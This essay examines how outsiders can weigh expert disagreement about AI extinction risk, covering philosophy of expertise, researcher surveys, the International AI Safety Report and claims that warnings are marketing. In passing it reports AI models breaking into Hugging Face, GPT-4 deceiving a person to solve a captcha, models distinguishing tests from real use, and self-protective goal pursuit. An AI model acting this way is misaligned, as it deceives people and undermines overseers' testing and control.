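Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, is well placed to judge whether a system trained on text understands it. Her judgement would not show whether the system is dangerous, because OpenAI's models could break into Hugging Face whether or not they understood anything.

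Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, argued in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that fears of an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. The difference between intelligence and motive is part of his subject, at least in humans. But Bostrom's argument applies to machines with almost any goal, not only those that want to dominate. Whether training produces systems that pursue goals in the way Bostrom describes is a machine learning question outside Pinker's field.

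Yudkowsky has no university degree, so he is not a trespasser by Levy's definition, which requires coming from another field. Goldman's definition of an expert does not mention degrees. Yudkowsky has worked on AI risk for more than two decades, came up with many of the arguments, and knows them as well as anyone, so he is an expert in the weaker sense. The thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires confident answers about whether AI can be controlled and how it would kill people, and nobody has shown expertise in the strong sense on either question.

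Prospect calls Coxon a junior researcher and finds it odd that his resignation set off the whole row. Goldman compares choosing between experts to a juror's choice between eyewitnesses, and a juror can find out whether a witness was at the scene and could see. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, mentions an unusually narrow sense of "expert" in which merely being in the right place can make someone an expert on some matter. In that sense, Coxon is an expert on the mood inside Anthropic, where he worked briefly. But he can't have witnessed what will happen by the end of the decade, so his view of that is the opinion of one technically trained person.

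### Bender's case for more kinds of expertise

Prospect reports that Bender objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In her view, journalists listen credulously to people from the industry, whether boosters or doomers, and either ignore the critics or put them in a "sceptics box". She wants "many different kinds of expertise" to counter the growing power of technology companies. Prospect adds that coverage of Coxon and Hubinger rested on the assumption that the people who make the technology must know best.

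Jon Kåre Time, a Norwegian science journalist, describes two precedents for her view in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts* (2025), a paper he wrote as a fellow of the Reuters Institute at Oxford. After the Chernobyl accident, scientists long dismissed what Welsh sheep farmers had observed about the fallout on their own land. AIDS activists taught themselves statistics and virology, and persuaded medical researchers to give patients faster access to the drug AZT. In both cases, people without the usual qualifications knew something that the qualified people needed.

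The usual argument for trusting insiders is that they see systems nobody else can, which is a real advantage on questions of capability. OpenAI, for instance, disclosed its own models' role in the Hugging Face break-in. The advantage shrinks once a company releases a model and outsiders can test it. It does not extend to politics or biology, where working at Anthropic gives an engineer no special insight.

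Bender and the insiders are also partly answering different questions. A government writing rules for AI companies may need a labour economist or a lawyer who has nothing to add on whether a system would hide its goals from its makers. The sociologist Harry Collins, whom Time interviewed, warns journalists that pluralism doesn't oblige them to include alternative voices on questions that need technical expertise. Bender's argument is persuasive about who should be in the discussion of AI, but it gives no one a reason to change their estimate of the risk of extinction.

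### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman suggests that when two experts contradict each other, an outsider can look at their arguments, interests and track records, at whether other experts agree with either of them, and at how people who know the field appraise them.

Much of any expert's argument is what Goldman calls "esoteric", meaning that outsiders cannot check it, but they can still watch how a dispute goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other keeps leaving objections unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more. For instance, a reader could see what was wrong with LeCun's comparison of AI fears to a religion without knowing any computer science. Polish and quickness are poor signs of expertise. Guerrero observes that a good coach can train a witness to respond confidently to an objection they cannot answer, and Levy expects well-prepared debaters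 to outshine real experts who are not skilled at debate.

Agreement is worth less than a head count suggests. Suppose an outsider gives a claim a 10% chance, and then learns that expert X believes it. Suppose also that X would be four times as likely to believe the claim if it were true as if it were false. The odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of about 31%. If expert Y is equally reliable and reached the same view independently, the odds rise to 16:9, or 64%. But if Y believes whatever X believes, Y's agreement was certain either way and the probability stays at 31%. In general, Y's agreement multiplies the odds of a claim H by

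P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

Goldman argues that this ratio is 1 whenever Y is as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right, even if Y follows X only some of the time.

How independent two people's judgements are depends on the claim. Hubinger and Marks talk to their own colleagues, so their support for Coxon adds to the evidence about what Anthropic's staff believe. Agreement among all three about extinction itself counts for less than agreement among three strangers, because they chose to work at the same company and have probably read many of the same arguments. Surveys can measure how widely other researchers agree.

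Degrees, prizes and jobs are appraisals by people in the field. They are good at screening out people who know nothing, but they don't help an outsider choose between Hinton and LeCun. They also certify only past work. Luc Montagnier shared a Nobel prize for discovering HIV and later supported homeopathy. Collins told Time that journalists usually want to know about the next thing, and that "the past credentials don't bear on the next thing".

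Goldman illustrates the influence of interests with a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs. The studies reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time when nonprofit organisations paid for them and 5% when drug companies did. Some of that gap could arise because companies choose to study drugs they already expect to do well, but an outsider still should not ignore it. An interest is a reason to give someone's claim less weight, but it does not make the claim false. With AI, people also disagree about whether extinction warnings help or hurt the companies whose staff give them.

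Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. An ordinary person cannot calculate the date of an eclipse, but can look up on the day and see whether the astronomer was right. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do by a given year can be checked the same way, but nobody can build up a record of predicting extinction. Levy adds a complication with the example of a car mechanic. If the new brake pads work, that shows the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, a researcher's record of building better and better models is good evidence that they can build models, but weak evidence that they are right about what the models will do to us.

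### Anderson's criteria

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic than Goldman. In a 2011 paper she argued that anyone with a normal education and internet access can work out whom to trust on a scientific question. Her method, which Time and Levy both describe, starts by ranking people by expertise, from laypeople at the bottom, through people trained in related fields and then active researchers in the field, to the field's leaders at the top. The outsider should give more weight to claims from people who rank higher.

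Anderson then recommends checking the person's honesty by looking for conflicts of interest, plagiarism, misleading statistics and misrepresentation of opponents. Next, she recommends checking whether the person is open to criticism. In her example of someone who isn't, an opponent of evolution says that there are no intermediate fossils between species. A palaeontologist lists the series of fossils that leads from a four-legged land animal to the modern whale, and the opponent repeats the claim. Anderson calls this "dialogical irrationality". She puts great weight on scientific consensus, and tells laypeople to suspend judgement if there isn't one.

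These checks work well against people who deny evolution or climate change, because the consensus is strong and the deniers often fail several checks at once. They help less with AI risk, where leaders of the field are on both sides. Some also mislead. Anderson distrusts researchers who take their ideas to the press before their peers. That would count against Yudkowsky, who has published mostly online and in popular books, but it does not show that his arguments are bad. The philosopher K. R. Harris, whose work Time cites, warns that charlatans are good at looking brave and open-minded, while real experts may refuse to debate them.

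If Anderson's method ends in suspended judgement here, Watson would partly agree. When specialists in one field disagree about its facts, he thinks their opinions cancel out for the time being, and outsiders should not settle the matter by turning to people who know less. Hinton and LeCun disagree in roughly this way. Specialists from different fields, by contrast, may only seem to contradict each other. In 2021 a British committee advised against Covid vaccines for 12- to 15-year-olds on medical grounds, and the government authorised them after also considering the effects on mental health and schooling. Coxon and Dinaburg are closer to this case, since Coxon predicted where the technology would lead and Dinaburg said where to start work. An outsider who suspends judgement about extinction still has a reason to support precautions whose drawbacks are small enough.

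### Levy's objection

Levy accepts that these are the right criteria and that people already use them, but he objects that using them to find out whom to trust takes expertise that outsiders lack. Independence is hard to judge because every scientist relies on other scientists, and how much reliance is healthy varies by discipline, so only someone who knows a discipline well can tell reasonable deference from groupthink. Funding is also hard to judge. Tobacco companies paid for research into real but rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking, and Levy thinks it takes expertise to see why that money was corrupting in a way that government grants are not.

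He concludes that people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. This fits the argument over AI fairly well. A reader who trusts universities sees Bender's professorship as a qualification and Hubinger's salary as a conflict of interest, while a reader who trusts the AI companies sees Hubinger's job as a qualification and thinks Bender is too far from the technology to know. Both readers check credentials and interests carefully, and neither has much reason to change their mind.

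Goldman's partial answer is that if outsiders can verify some experts by their track records, they can reasonably trust the people those experts train and recommend. Their trust then has a basis besides more trust. Levy replies that disputes tend not to last when track records are easy to read. This is partly right but too sweeping. Credentials favoured the MIT-linked ransomware paper, and security specialists had to raise the alarm, but then anyone could check the advisories it cited. Levy himself notes that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than finding one. His objection is convincing about the whole question of extinction but weaker about the smaller claims used to support an answer to it.

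### Experts with interests of their own

Guerrero worries about experts' honesty as much as their knowledge. He writes about situations where an expert knows much more than the listener, both know it, and their interests differ enough to give some reason for doubt. The listener may then have to find out up to four things: whether the speaker is an expert, whether they are more expert than a rival, whether they believe what they are saying, and whether this particular statement is likely to be true. Even Seymour grants that Coxon is sincere, which settles the third question but not whether the statement is likely to be true.

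Guerrero argues that disclosing interests helps less than people hope because almost every expert has some. Experts, including academics who criticise AI companies, want prestige and influence as well as money. He puts more hope in arrangements that make an expert share the listener's risk. When people feared that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000, the officials responsible for preparing China Southern Airlines were to be in the air at midnight. AI developers share the risk too, since extinction would include them. But the airline officials had little to gain from failing to prepare, whereas a developer who takes the risk and avoids disaster may become very rich.

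Guerrero also proposes that a neutral body run a public database of experts, recording their credentials, successes and lapses of honesty. Journalists could draw a hundred names at random and see how opinion divided, instead of calling whoever was willing to talk. This is a good idea for medicine, but for AI risk somebody would first have to decide whether linguists, security engineers and self-taught theorists belong on the list, and Bender and the industry disagree about that.

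### What a journalist can do

Time thinks that the problem of choosing between experts may never have a philosophical solution, but that journalists are better placed than most outsiders because they can call many experts and ask each about the others. Kai Kupferschmidt, who covers infectious diseases for the journal *Science*, told him that he keeps talking to people until he hears nothing new. He cannot say which of ten virologists is the best, but he can find ten whom the field respects and ask what they think of a claim one of them has made. Zvi Reich, who studies journalism at Ben-Gurion University, recommends a "shadow board", a standing panel of trusted specialists for every subject a reporter regularly covers. On AI risk, such a panel would need members for all four questions, and machine-learning researchers alone would lack much of the relevant expertise.

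The political theorist Alfred Moore told Time that there are no shortcuts, and that journalists are already judging expertise when they decide whom to quote. Time therefore recommends that reporters be open about that judgement by telling readers what the person's field is, what findings support the claim, whether the person is reporting research or campaigning, and why the journalist chose them. It also advises reporters to ask experts how certain they are, on what evidence, and what would change their minds.

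According to Prospect, when Hinton defended Hubinger's figure on the BBC's *Newsnight*, the presenter answered, "Wow. Oh my god." If she had followed Time's advice, she would have asked what evidence supported the figure, how much of that evidence came from Hinton's own field, and what would persuade him to lower the figure.

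## How far AI experts agree about the risk

A reporter without time to call ten specialists can write "experts say", which suggests a consensus. A consensus exists when nearly everyone competent to judge a claim accepts it after a fair chance to object. An average of experts' estimates does not show that they agree. If half of a field put the risk of extinction at zero and the other half put it at 20%, the average would be 10%, though nobody in the field would believe that figure.

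"Experts say" may refer to an average of experts' answers, a majority who ticked "agree", or a signed statement, such as the sentence on extinction that the Center for AI Safety published in 2023. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reports a later statement, the July 2026 call by more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies for an international framework that could slow development. Signatures show that the signers accept the wording, but not how many colleagues read it and declined, so nobody can calculate from them what share of experts agree. Experts may also write a report together, which requires wording that most of them can accept.

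Articles about what AI experts think sometimes cover only five people. In *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025), the news site The Conversation put that question to five experts, and three said no. Eleven months later, International Business Times published *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, whose five included Hinton, Yudkowsky and Coxon. The second group is unanimous because the article collects warnings.

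### The main surveys

Many of the numbers quoted in the public debate come from four surveys. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers for probabilities. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked them to name the one thing that worried them most. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked a smaller group which statements about AI they accepted. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds.

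| Survey | Date | Who answered | Share of those invited | Most quoted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 authors from six leading AI conferences and journals | 15% | median of 5% for extinction or something similar |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers, in 92 countries | about 4% | 3% name existential risk as their greatest worry |
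| Field | published 2025 | 111 graduate students, researchers and engineers | 10% | 78% say technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |
| Saeri and colleagues | September–November 2025 | 272 specialists in AI risk, in 37 countries | 20%, where known | 18 of 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 |

The median estimate in the survey by Grace and colleagues was 5%, so half of the researchers gave that figure or higher. The mean was 16% because a minority gave very high figures. Most respondents (68%) thought that good outcomes from machines able to outdo people at every task were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

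*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, uses this survey to support its claim of "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. It cites the 38% of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, along with the 2023 statement and remarks by famous people. But 62% gave those outcomes less than a 10% chance, so the figure shows that a large minority is worried. The survey also found that 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. This would have been better evidence for the proposal because it is closer to a consensus, though only about research priorities.

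The survey is also three years old. In 2022, respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060, but in 2023 the date was 2047. Opinions changed that much in about a year, so they may have changed a lot since.

Field's most quoted figure, that 78% of experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, is weaker than it sounds. The results table gives 77%, and 43% of the experts agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are "generally overstated". Since these percentages add up to 120, at least about a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. The two are compatible, because a person can think that a risk deserves attention and that campaigners exaggerate it.

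Field also tested how well the experts knew the ideas behind the warnings. Only 21% were well or fairly well acquainted with "instrumental convergence", the term for Bostrom's point about why almost any system would protect itself. Field writes in the abstract that 21% had *heard* of it, which is too low, since 37% knew at least a little about it. Experts who knew the idea were less likely to call the risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. The correlation was –0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the experts' answers. Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. When Field gave the experts a short text to read, such as one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on alignment, their opinions hardly changed.

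The Delphi study counts an outcome as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. The panel's average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 was highest for AI with dangerous capabilities, at 21.5% if companies and governments add no new safeguards. With practical, affordable safeguards, it fell to 12%. Saeri and colleagues set no test for consensus on these probabilities, and the experts differed sharply about them. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know, so each average is based on between 34 and 163 people. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for such a panel may be unusually worried, and that skilled forecasters often give extreme outcomes lower odds than specialists do.

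In the newest poll, the online publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, a month after Coxon's resignation. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. But 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, and 29.1% expected it to be bad. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the most advanced development. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of surveyed researchers wanted to slow or stop it. This may be the same poll, with those who wanted to stop development added in. With 103 respondents, even a random sample could be off by nine points in either direction.

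Some surveys of "experts" question people from other professions. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, questioned 111 national security specialists in partnership with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. According to the announcement, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% judged that the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe had reached or passed the limit they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI. This is much better evidence of how much risk these specialists will tolerate than of whether anyone can control an advanced AI system.

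### Two headlines that can both be true

The headlines "Only 3% worry about extinction" and "most experts see a real risk" look contradictory, and each is based on a large survey. The first comes from a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues. Karanam, who worked on the survey, wrote about it in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answered that it "suggests not". Of the 3,718 people who answered the question, 3.4% were concerned about extinction. Malicious use was the most common concern, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs.

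Imagine 100 researchers with these opinions:

| Number of researchers | Their probability of extinction | Their greatest worry about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | extinction |
| 55 | 5% | criminals, misinformation, lost jobs and so on |
| 42 | 1% | criminals, misinformation, lost jobs and so on |

In an imaginary group of 100 AI researchers, three name extinction as their greatest worry and 58 give it at least a 5% chance. These proportions are close to the real ones, since 58% of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

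The respondents in the table are being consistent. A researcher who sees misinformation every day and puts the chance of extinction at one in twenty, some decades off, may well name misinformation as the bigger worry. Similarly, few homeowners would say that fire is their biggest worry about their house, but many insure against it.

The Delphi panel shows the same effect among real people. The experts who rated AI's dangerous capabilities gave that risk a higher chance of catastrophe than any of the other 23 risks received, yet only 21.6% of the panel put it among their top three concerns. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth for severity.

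The first headline is accurate only if "worry about" means "worry about most". O'Donovan and colleagues counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately, although adding them would bring the total to 8.4% at most. In the second headline, "real risk" may mean one chance in twenty, and the question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. The 3% is good evidence that extinction is not the main worry of most AI researchers, but it doesn't show that they think the probability is negligible, because nobody asked them to estimate it.

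### Who answers

A survey of volunteers can be badly unrepresentative. The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a version of the extinction question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% before the event, compared with 16.2% among the researchers in 2023. The slightly different wording and the two-year gap may explain some of the difference, but people who choose to attend such an event are also likely to be more worried than most.

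Refusals can distort a survey of researchers too. Grace and colleagues invited roughly 20,000 people, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the questions and declined. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he thought many of them took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". If researchers who share his opinion tend to refuse, the published average is too high.

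Half of the people who answered put the risk at 5% or more, but 85% of those invited did not answer. The true share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 7.5%, if all the others would have given lower figures, to 92.5%, if they would all have given 5% or more. Neither extreme is plausible. To guard against bias from non-response, Grace and colleagues paid participants, kept the invitation vague about the subject and compared response rates across groups. Most groups responded at similar rates. Only about 10% of respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so the survey does not seem to have drawn mainly people already preoccupied with the risk.

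Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey by Grace and colleagues because she doesn't usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that busy senior people were missing from it. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the estimates, which answers part of her objection. She also complained that they had left out the conferences on AI and ethics. That is a fair criticism, because researchers who study bias and privacy are experts on AI's harms, and including them would probably have changed the results.

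The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues has the same weakness. They report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Their 99,516 invitations produced 4,260 usable replies, a rate of 4.3%. The sample also includes scientists who only apply AI to their own subject.

### What the question suggests

Dietterich objected in particular to questions that told respondents to assume machines will one day outperform people at every task. Not every researcher accepts that assumption, and estimates that depend on it will be higher than those that don't. The 38% figure comes from such a question. But the assumption alone doesn't explain the high figures, because when Grace and colleagues asked about extinction directly, without the assumption, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave extinction at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording.

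Other effects of wording are harder to dismiss. In one group, 47% gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. In a second group, 51% gave at least a 10% chance that this would happen *because people could not control advanced AI*. The second event is one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more likely. The difference is small, and the groups contained different people, but naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

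Grace and colleagues found a much bigger inconsistency when they asked when advanced AI would arrive. Respondents gave an even chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put the same milestone for every *occupation* at 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by how the questions were framed. If researchers are this unsure about when AI will be able to do their jobs, their 5% estimate of the chance of extinction is a rough impression.

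Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it, because the questions did not say how AI would cause extinction. Grace replied that it is important to know whether researchers think existential risk is a concern. Both are right. The survey is useful evidence of what researchers believe, but Dietterich doubts that most of them analysed the risk carefully before answering.

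O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all, because doing so treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. But their own question let respondents name only one worry, which meant leaving out any others. The question was not designed to support the team's description of the result as a "corrective" to talk of extinction.

### Ten colleagues are not ten witnesses

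Grace and colleagues point out that the average of many rough guesses can be fairly accurate. The mistakes cancel out when people make different ones, but not when they share the same one.

Suppose that *n* people make estimates with errors of similar size, and that the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n – 1)r)

people who judged independently. If ten colleagues share training, an employer and a reading list, and *r* is 0.5, they are worth about 1.8 independent people. With *r* at 0.2, they are worth 3.6. Even 2,778 people are worth only five when *r* is 0.2, and adding thousands more would hardly help. Nobody knows the real value of *r* for AI researchers, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly shared mistakes reduce the value of a crowd.

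*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the extinction question. The models learned from much the same text, probably including reports of human researchers' answers. Their agreement on 10% is some evidence of what people have written about the risk, but almost no evidence of how large the risk is.

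People who work on AI safety are not all alike, but they share a good deal. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Thomas Larsen, who used to work there, on how AI might make a deadly virus. A reader could easily take them for independent sources. The field also attracts people who already think the danger is serious. In Field's survey, safety researchers strongly disagreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, but most of them came from a single AI safety fellowship that Field was also part of, so their agreement partly reflects who applies to it.

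The critics are not independent of one another either. Thierer and Weiss-Blatt have both criticised panic about AI, and they have written about it together, so quoting one to confirm the other adds less support than it seems to. Van Erven argues that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, and O'Donovan and colleagues also contrast speculative risks with present ones. If ten critics have taken an argument from the same few books and articles, the tenth adds little to the first. Engineers at the same AI company also share an employer and a daily routine, and spending all day fixing a chatbot's mistakes may make it hard for them to imagine the chatbot taking over.

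Agreement among experts with the same training can still be useful if their shared assumptions can be tested. Structural engineers learn from the same textbooks, but collapsing bridges would reveal errors in them. Nobody can test a shared assumption about extinction in that way.

An expert adds more when they bring new evidence. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps that making a virus depends on the right order, temperature and conditions, and fails if one piece is out of place. He is one person, but most machine-learning researchers have never studied this question. It also counts for something when experts depart from the opinion of those around them, because they can't simply have picked up their view at work. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who is now at the AI Now Institute, objects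 that predictions of extinction can't be disproved. Hinton spent decades building neural networks before he began to warn about them.

Hinton's 10–20% estimate already allows for other people's disagreement, so a survey that averaged it with their estimates would count their opinions twice, once in their own answers and again in his.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have also asked experts to report jointly on what they know. The International AI Safety Report grew out of Britain's 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, chairs it. More than 100 independent experts worked on the second edition, which came out in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to an advisory panel, but the writers had the final say over the content.

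The 2026 report records wide disagreement among experts about how likely loss of control is. It describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. It concludes that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving at relevant skills, such as working on their own for longer. It also says that models have become better at telling a test from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable.

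The report is more cautious than its chair, Bengio, might have been alone. He said in 2023 that he saw a 20% probability of a catastrophic outcome. Joint reports usually leave out the strongest opinions on each side, so readers can be fairly confident of what this one asserts. But it is a poor guide to how many experts hold each opinion, since nobody counted votes. Its judgement about existing systems also predates the Hugging Face break-in by five months.

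### The comparison with climate science

Climate scientists have a measurable consensus, which is why it is wrong to compare people who doubt AI risk with people who deny climate change, as campaigners sometimes do. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues examined the abstracts of 11,944 papers on climate change published between 1991 and 2011. About a third of the abstracts took a position on whether people are causing global warming, and 97% of those supported the claim that they are. Critics have complained that this figure leaves out the other two-thirds, but authors have little reason to restate something their readers already accept, and fewer than one abstract in 100 rejected the claim.

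A similar count of papers on AI risk would mostly measure who had chosen to write about the subject, rather than how far experts agree. Bareis and colleagues found only 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk to review, and researchers who think extinction is a fantasy seldom write papers about it.

Climate scientists also have separate kinds of evidence. Thermometers, satellites, ice cores and the physics of carbon dioxide all support the same conclusion, and a fault in the satellites would not affect the ice cores. This makes up for much of the independence that scientists lose by sharing the same training. AI researchers have no such variety of evidence about human extinction, because it has never happened and the systems that might cause it do not yet exist.

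Member governments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change approve the summary of each main report line by line, so every sentence in it has the agreement of oil-exporting countries as well as scientists. The International AI Safety Report does not need that approval, which protects it from political pressure but means that a government can take part without accepting its conclusions.

Researchers could still reach a measurable consensus on some of the smaller questions behind the risk, such as whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test, because they can run experiments and publish the results. They disagree about the risk of extinction itself. This disagreement is not reassuring, since a majority of the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave an outcome as bad as extinction at least a 5% chance.

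## Whether warnings from AI companies are marketing

The best-known warnings of extinction come from people who work, or used to work, for companies that sell AI. Some critics think this tells the public all it needs to know, because a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also calling it powerful. In steps, their argument is:

1. AI companies gain customers, investors and influence when their products seem powerful.
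2. Warnings of catastrophe make the products seem powerful.
3. The warnings are therefore marketing.
4. Listeners should therefore discount them.

Socialists and conservatives both make this argument, and Huang has made it from inside the industry.

### The case that fear sells

Coxon insisted on X that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, replies that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising". Serazio argues that AI is enormously expensive and its business model is still speculative, so investors have to believe they are buying into one of the most powerful technologies in history. A machine that could end civilisation fits that description, and a customer may conclude that it can also handle office email. In Serazio's view, the warnings help to sell AI whether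 or not anyone intends them to.

Huang was blunter at a Goldman Sachs conference two days after Coxon resigned. Townhall (2026), a conservative site, quotes him asking, "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" In May, Emily Bender had already told the BBC that the warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". She also said they distract from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which is evidence for at least some of the claims she called unsubstantiated.

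Critics have a more specific complaint about how OpenAI described GPT-4. The model's system card, a document describing its tests and failures, included a story of GPT-4 tricking a person into solving a captcha, the kind of puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and others have since repeated the story. Quanta Magazine (2026) points out that OpenAI left out the prompts and human interventions behind it, and suggests that companies volunteer such accounts because they are "the best advertising money can't buy". The complaint about the omission is fair whatever OpenAI's motive, since it gave readers a wrong idea of what the model had done on its own.

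Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies' warnings are aimed at winning weaker laws as much as customers. The article contrasts these companies with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research, a tactic other industries copied. AI executives, in this account, instead talk about disasters that have not happened, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and implies that only the companies building AI can control it.

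Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. American and European documents on AI risk from 2016 and 2021 did not mention the collapse of society. By September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the words of that year's extinction statement. A few months later, she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

Another possible explanation for the timing is that ChatGPT had come out in between and changed many people's ideas of what AI could do. The final AI Act also put extra duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Commission's 2021 draft had not done. If talk of future risk was meant to spare the companies from regulation, it partly backfired. Kayser-Bril also notes that the nuclear industry always played down the danger of its reactors. That would be odd if admitting to a catastrophic risk were good for business.

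### What happened to the money

The weeks after Coxon's resignation were a rough test of whether warnings about AI benefit AI companies financially. On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down. On Monday, Nvidia fell 3%, AMD 4% and Intel 6%, while SoftBank, a large shareholder in OpenAI, fell 11%, according to Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* reports that Altman said OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, citing safety concerns.

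Shares in Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg (2026) explains in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that investors were starting to separate the firms that need endless spending on AI from those that could profit by cutting it.

Investors were reacting to the proposed slowdown more than to the danger. A company could in principle warn of doom, propose nothing, and keep the glamour without unsettling investors, but politicians made that difficult. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that within about 36 hours of Coxon's post, Senator Chris Murphy was accusing the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first" and Representative Ted Lieu was renewing his push for an AI kill switch. Even Ted Cruz, who usually argues for beating China, said that guardrails were needed. The companies were in "full panic" about losing control of the politics. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled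 out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic later listed "public backlash" and "sweeping regulatory responses" among the threats to its business. Big Technology concluded that if the warnings were a marketing attempt, they were "a massive failure".

The newsletter also thought that the row could hurt both companies' plans to sell shares. OpenAI did postpone its sale, but Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, and the price closed 17% higher on the first day. Its prospectus had warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as DMNews reported in *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Jacobin had remarked in September that talk of extinction had not hurt business, and that turned out to be right for Anthropic. But the sale does not show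 that the talk helped, because the company took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter alone, and investors may have bought the shares despite the warning.

The companies' advertisements are better evidence of what they think sells, and these seem to prefer reassurance. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The commercials he describes show people leaving a book club's schedule, a child's fan letter or a eulogy to AI.

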